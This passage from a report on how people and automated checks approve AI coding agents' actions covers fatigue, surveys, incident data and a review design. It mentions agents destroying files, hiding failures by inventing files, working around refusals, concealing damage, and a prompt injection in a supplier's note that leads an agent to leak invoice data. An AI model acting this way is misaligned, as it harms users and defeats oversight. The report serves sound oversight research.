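| Out-of-scope actions | 24 | 84 | 35 |
| Approved by mistake | 54% | 93% | 80% |
| Permitted actions blocked by mistake | 37% | 10% | 31% |

None of the three checks blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones. But 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a limit that did not appear in the user's request or in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. Under the answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but a check approved deleting someone else's.

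When Yang and colleagues added the missing limits to the requests and resubmitted those 132 actions, the checks approved between 8% and 26% of them, and wrongful blocks also fell. The high miss rates were therefore mostly due to missing information. Because the tasks were designed to be ambiguous, these rates don't measure how often a check fails in everyday work. Still, a check can catch 89% of obviously dangerous commands and be poor at inferring what a user meant.

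A person approving her own agent's actions has an advantage here, because she knows what she wanted done, such as whose files to delete. No study has shown people the same 143 actions, so nobody knows how much that knowledge helps. Yan's participants knew exactly what they had asked the assistant to do, but those who decided on every action still approved 40% of the actions that went beyond their request.

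### What developers report

Independent surveys suggest that many developers do not always read permission prompts carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

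Selective attention can be sensible. In the same survey, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to change or delete files or gain extra privileges, and 64% at requests they didn't expect. This saves time on harmless requests, but it works only if users notice which requests are risky. Most of Anthropic's testers apparently missed the risk, even though the command was clearly dangerous.

Developers who are careful about an agent's code aren't necessarily careful about its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, about half of whom said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these careful reviewers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewing the finished code might not reveal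 that an agent had read a password file or deleted something elsewhere on the computer.

Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more casually. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more approvals without close review for six of the seven types of action.

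Both surveys relied on people's own accounts of their behaviour, and neither drew a random sample. Wu and colleagues also discarded nearly two-thirds of their responses, mostly because people had finished suspiciously fast. Approving an action without close review isn't always careless, but it is harder to defend for passwords and other sensitive files, which 21% of respondents often let agents read without looking closely.

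### When agents damage files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. The agent had done confirmed harm in 158 of them. The rest described demonstrated attacks, or weaknesses that might allow harm.

Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and many of these users had done so because there were so many prompts. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision. A few reports involved both problems.

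The user was rarely the only cause. The model's mistakes contributed to 168 reports, and failures in the software around the model, including its safeguards, contributed to 218. In 40% of the harmful or demonstrated cases where the outcome was known, nobody could fully undo the damage. Users usually noticed at once, but in about one case in six they found out later or not at all. They could not rely on the agent to warn them, since it carried on as though nothing had happened in 68% of the cases where its reaction was known.

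These reports show that the damage from a wrong approval can be permanent, and that checking an agent's work at the end may be too late. They can't show how often agents cause damage or how often people prevent it, because someone who loses a year of work is probably more likely to post about it than someone who refuses a bad command.

### Interrupting instead of approving

Experienced users seem to supervise differently from beginners. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among those with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is a stretch of work between one user message and the next stop.)

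Anthropic suggests that experienced users still oversee agents, but by stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. This is plausible, since a user who approves each action can redirect the agent by refusing and has less need to interrupt it. But an agent that doesn't stop for approval also works for longer at a stretch, which in itself makes interruptions more likely.

Most interruptions may have little to do with danger. The most common reason, accounting for 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical information or a correction, and another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that the developers they studied rarely watched agents work and focused on planning beforehand and reviewing afterwards, which is too late to stop a deletion.

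Automatic approval is now a default setting as well as a choice made by experienced users. In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that a later version of Claude Code made it the default on every plan in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Many new users may therefore never get into the habit of approving commands one by one.

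### Does using agents weaken the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people who supervise agents gradually lose the abilities that supervision requires. An agent produces more than its user can follow, so she starts relying on shortcuts, such as trusting a confident summary. Because the agent does the work, she also gets less practice at it and becomes worse at spotting mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar "irony of automation" in 1983, in which a more reliable machine leaves its operator less prepared for its rare failures.

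Mitchell and colleagues add that the problem could reinforce itself. Developers may use people's approvals to train or evaluate agents. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training could favour agents that produce smooth, oversimplified plans, which would make careful review even harder.

They answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that she must authorise as it works, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. Another objection is that clearer explanations and better logs will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but say that a tired user may not read them and that a fluent explanation can increase her trust in a bad decision. A third is that better-behaved models will make oversight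 unnecessary. They reply that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on users' preferences may reward qualities that make people less sceptical.

The early steps of the argument have better evidence than the later ones. People do rely on shortcuts, and Anthropic's testers caught less as their sessions went on. But a decline within one session suggests lost attention, which may return after a rest, rather than lost skill. Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite on declining skills comes from other kinds of automation or from people writing with chatbots. A convincing test would follow the same people for months and measure how many planted errors they catch, ideally comparing them with similar people who don't use agents. Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop as a possibility but have not observed it.

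If they are right, automated checks could prevent most of the immediate harm but worsen the loss of skill. When auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. By then the user may not have judged a command for hours, and the commands to be approved come from a session in which the check has repeatedly blocked actions.

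## Which lessons carry over to the approval of AI actions?

Approving an AI agent's actions has a lot in common with older sign-offs. There are many requests, few of them are bad, and saying no takes the approver time. Measures that gave other approvers feedback or guidance on what to look for should therefore help here too, and software makes some of them much easier to carry out. But agents work faster than people and can write a plausible case for almost anything, and the person who approves an action is often the one who wants it done.

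### What agents change

When a Utah judge refuses a warrant, the officer has to revise and resubmit the application, but an agent can try another route within seconds. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that after several refusals the agent carried on with a different approach, and it was unclear whether the agent still respected the intended limit. A refusal therefore needs to cover the result the user wants to prevent, such as sending a file outside the company, and not just one command. The agent also has to wait for the answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that if the agent keeps working, a refusal may come after later steps have taken effect.

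The person approving an agent's action has usually also given the agent its task, so she wants to say yes. Mitchell and colleagues see this double role as an incentive not to intervene. This matters most when the agent can email customers or change a shared database, because other people then bear most of the loss if the action goes wrong.

Applicants have always written persuasively, but a police officer swears to the facts and an exporter who lies risks prosecution. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI system can't be punished or made to answer for its actions. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid their failures by inventing files or giving unsupported results. Approvers therefore need a record of events from a source other than the agent.

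*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested such a record on 80 unpaid volunteers. Each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note led the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file. The agent then asked to send that file to the auditor. The user had approved the auditor as a recipient, so this last step looked harmless on its own.

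Volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55% of the forbidden actions. Those who also saw the exact action, the user's instructions and a full log approved 32.5%. A third group saw the same facts as the log, arranged to show the action's consequences, and approved 24.2%. The gap between the second and third groups could be due to chance, but the gap between the first and third is large.

Volunteers with the arranged facts also refused more legitimate requests, 14% compared with 8%, so they were partly more cautious. But they were also better at telling bad requests from legitimate ones, with a sensitivity of about 1.8 compared with 1.3. Their median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16. People might do worse at work, where far fewer than half the requests are bad.

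### Which measures gain and which lose

The table gives a judgement of how well the main measures from earlier cases would work with AI agents. Few of them have been tested directly with agents.

| Measure | What is different with agents | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Planted tests | Software can show a fake request and discard it after the answer | Stronger |
| Audits with regular feedback | Logs can record every action, so nobody has to stand and watch | Stronger |
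| Telling reviewers what to look for | A prompt can name the risk in each request, but users may get used to it | Stronger at first |
| Blocking dangerous requests | A rule works instantly, but the agent may find another way to the same result | Mixed |
| Grading warnings by severity | Software can use the details of each case, but may misjudge what the user meant | Mixed |
| Written reasons that colleagues can read | An agent can produce a good reason for anything | Weaker, unless the user writes it |
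| Explaining the decision back | The user can ask an AI system for the explanation | Weaker |
| One standing choice | A careless answer can permit deletions and payments as well as cookies | Weaker |

Requiring doctors to give written reasons for prescribing antibiotics probably reduced prescribing because they had to defend their decisions to colleagues. An AI agent has no reputation to protect, so making it justify each action would mostly give the user more to read. Users might still reconsider deleting a database if they had to write their own reason for it, but not if they had to write reasons fifty times a day.

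Software also makes many actions reversible, while surgery seldom is. A company can copy files before an agent deletes them, or hold outgoing emails for ten minutes. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether the user could recover from an action. If she could, the action may not need her approval.

### Why sending everything to a person can be worse

A company that worries about dangerous actions might ask people to review more of them. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used a simulation to show how this could let more of them through. In the simulation, a program scores 125 coding actions for risk. Those below a threshold go ahead automatically, and a person reviews the rest. Her chance of catching a dangerous action depends on how many reviews she has already done:

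r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where r is her reliability, ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is her capacity, the number she can do before she starts to tire. With a capacity of 25, she catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, half of them around the 50th review, and one in five from the 65th onwards.

| Capacity | Share of actions reviewed at the best setting | Dangerous actions passed at the best setting | Dangerous actions passed when she reviews everything |
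|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing everything does worse because harmless actions use up attention the reviewer needs for dangerous ones. But in this model, every action that skips review goes through, while even a tired reviewer catches a fifth of the dangerous ones. Reviewing fewer actions therefore helps only if the actions the program exempts from review are mostly harmless. If it chose the exemptions at random, she would catch more by reviewing everything.

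Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, so the simulation shows only that more review could reduce safety. Anthropic's testers also caught less as their sessions went on, but they caught only about 17% of dangerous commands at the start, far below the 100% Turan assumed. The mix of simulated actions was also unusual, because Turan counted 83 of the 125 as dangerous, including 52 that merely needed someone's approval. Real agents mostly propose harmless actions, so a good filter could save a larger share of the reviewer's attention. People may also recover between requests, which the formula doesn't allow for, and someone could deliberately overload a reviewer with requests to exploit her fatigue.

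Fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote their own rules saw about 11 prompts instead of 18 but blocked fewer unauthorised actions. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the result doesn't contradict Turan. It suggests that a company should measure the catch rate after cutting prompts rather than assume it has improved.

### A design for 500 actions a day

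Suppose a company's agent proposes 500 actions every working day, and one in 500 is bad. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a way to sort actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Fixed rules forbid some actions and allow low-risk ones, and a person decides on the rest. The design here adds an automated check for medium-risk actions. The numbers in the table are invented, but the catch rates are close to experimental results.

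| Group | Example | Actions a day | Bad actions in 100 days | Assumed catch rate | Bad actions that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Editing a draft that has saved versions | 400 | 20 | 0% | 20 |
| Checked by machine | Changing a shared setting that a colleague can restore | 88 | 40 | 85% | 6 |
| Sent to a person | Deleting customer records or paying a supplier | 12 | 40 | 75% | 10 |

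If a person reviewed all 500 actions and caught 15% of the bad ones, roughly the rate of Anthropic's testers, 34 of the 40 worst would get through instead of 10. At 33 seconds each, the reviews would take more than four and a half hours a day, compared with 36 minutes for twelve three-minute reviews.

The benefit depends heavily on the reviewer's 75% catch rate. Volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues did about that well, but half of the requests they reviewed were bad, compared with one in 30 here. If she caught only 40%, 24 of the worst actions would get through. That would still be better than asking her to review everything, but the company would need to know how many she was missing.

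Mistakes in sorting actions could do as much harm as the reviewer's mistakes. If the rules treated ten of the 40 worst actions as harmless, those ten would go through without anyone seeing them. Yan's program, which used a language model to classify an agent's tools from their descriptions, agreed with people about the main action of 90% of the tools in a deliberately difficult set of 100. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends using fixed rules for the final classification, because text the agent has read could mislead a language model.

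Rules that check one action at a time would also miss the invoice file, which became dangerous because of earlier steps. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from. It detected 89% of 120 violations, and when it could block actions, it cut the share of successful attacks on one agent from 43% to 5%.

For each of the 12 requests, the reviewer should see the user's original instructions, the exact action and its likely consequences, with links to the record of events. AWS also recommends showing her the agent's reasoning, which may help her understand an unusual request. The reasoning should be separate from the record, since a fluent explanation can persuade a tired reviewer. If nobody answers in time, AWS recommends a safe fallback, usually blocking the action. Reid and colleagues add that reviewers need the authority to stop the agent, withdraw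 its access or reverse what it has done. If a mistake would mainly hurt other people, the reviewer should not be the user who assigned the task.

The company could then plant one bad request a day among the 12 real requests she reviews. About one in nine of the requests she sees would be bad, instead of one in 30, which might also make her less likely to miss the real bad ones. If she caught 15 of the first 20 planted requests, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%. If she caught 75 of 100, the range would narrow to about 65% to 83%. Ten reviewers who each had one test a day would reach 100 tests in two working weeks, but the result would be a catch rate for the team, not for any one reviewer.

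The planted requests need to be clearly wrong, because reviewers may disagree about borderline ones. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The most pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. The company should also count wrongful refusals, which would come to nearly two a day at the 14% rate in the study by Hossain and colleagues.

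Even a good design can run out of time as an agent becomes more productive. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states the limit as

V × L ≤ C,

where V is the number of items to review, L is the time each needs, and C is the time reviewers have. Thirteen requests a day, including the planted one, take 39 minutes. If the reviewer has an hour and the number of requests doubles every year, she will run out of time in seven or eight months. Doubling her hours would gain only one more year.

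Naito wants institutions such as patent offices and courts to limit how much work arrives for review, though they can't easily control how much other people submit. A company can slow down its own agent, so it has less excuse for letting reviewers fall behind. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer, then adding reviewers or pausing less important agents when requests exceed it.

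### Three views of the human approver

Anthropic would replace most approvals of single actions with automated checks, which don't get tired and, in its own test, caught far more dangerous commands than people did. A company can also improve a check for all its users at once. Anthropic changed its check after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, found attacks that got past it. On a second set of attacks, which Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

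Automated checks still make mistakes, and Naito argues that the number of serious failures matters more than the rate. If agents propose three times as many dangerous actions and a check's miss rate halves, 50% more dangerous actions get through. Naito also objects that somebody has to verify the automated checker. Planted tests can do much of that, since they can measure a machine's catch rate as easily as a person's. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, so it disagrees with supporters of human review partly about how many actions need it.

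Mitchell and colleagues propose redesigning the work so that people can oversee it properly. Reviewers might write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or examine related changes together once they are finished. Employers would schedule breaks, rotate staff and have them regularly do the work without AI. If a reviewer missed a planted error, her employer could give her a break or retraining. Some of these measures would work even when a reviewer doesn't notice that her attention is slipping.

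But the redesign takes time from the work that agents are supposed to speed up, and early evidence suggests that people dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results in performance reviews. The evidence is also indirect, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes the link between older research on automation and the oversight of software agents as an analogy that nobody has measured. The redesign is easier to justify for an agent that changes hospital prescriptions than for one that tidies a programmer's folders.

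Approval can also be worth keeping mainly because it makes someone accountable. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, starts from the principle that humans must remain accountable for agents, but says that continuous oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale. A person who expects to answer for an action may think harder about it, and anyone harmed by the action needs a person who has a duty to respond.

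IMDA doesn't endorse approval without scrutiny, and having a name on record is a poor reason to keep such approvals. A reviewer with two seconds per action would be a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system she can't control. It would be fairer to hold accountable the manager who decided what the agent could do without asking, because he had time to consider the decision and the authority to change it. A record of that decision would also be more useful to an investigator than a record of 500 approval clicks a day.

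These views conflict less than they appear to, because they suit different actions. An automated check is probably best for a routine command, and a well-supported reviewer for an irreversible payment. In both cases, somebody should be accountable for the rules.

### Guidance and missing evidence

Official guidance mostly recommends reserving human approval for the riskiest actions. In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). According to Cybersecurity Dive, it recommends human approval "where the cost of error is high", such as when an agent resets a system or deletes critical records. IMDA recommends approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and AWS warns that sending every action to a person leads to rubber-stamping.

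AWS also says that a standing permission should cover only a specific command or resource, rather than approve a whole type of action without limits. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands in advance. But many of these rules allowed anything run through a language such as Python, which in practice means almost any command.

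The guidance differs more on how to check the reviewers. IMDA recommends auditing human oversight regularly and tracking how often people overrule the agent and how quickly they respond, though neither figure measures the share of errors they catch. In a report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues recommend planting known errors and counting how many of them reviewers catch.

More than 100 contributors from 13 countries set out shared principles for managing agents after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They recommended having humans decide at set points, chosen according to an action's risk and reversibility, and using a mix of approvals, monitoring, batch review and help from AI. They also recommended relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. That is sensible if the company has measured reliability independently, but a long record of approvals given as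 a formality is very little evidence that the agent is reliable.

No published trial seems to have tested a full design like the one above on people doing their own work. There is also no good evidence on whether planted tests make agent users more careful, or whether a separate reviewer catches more than the user who assigned the task. Turan calls for a study that measures how quickly real reviewers tire.

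Companies that make agents could run such trials more easily than hospitals. They could assign planted tests and separate reviewers to users at random, as the antibiotic trial did with its measures, then compare how many bad requests each group caught. Every group would need a few planted requests to make the comparison fair, but only the groups assigned to testing would learn their results. The companies already control the prompts and keep the logs, so the main drawbacks would be the time it takes users and the risk of publishing a disappointing catch rate.
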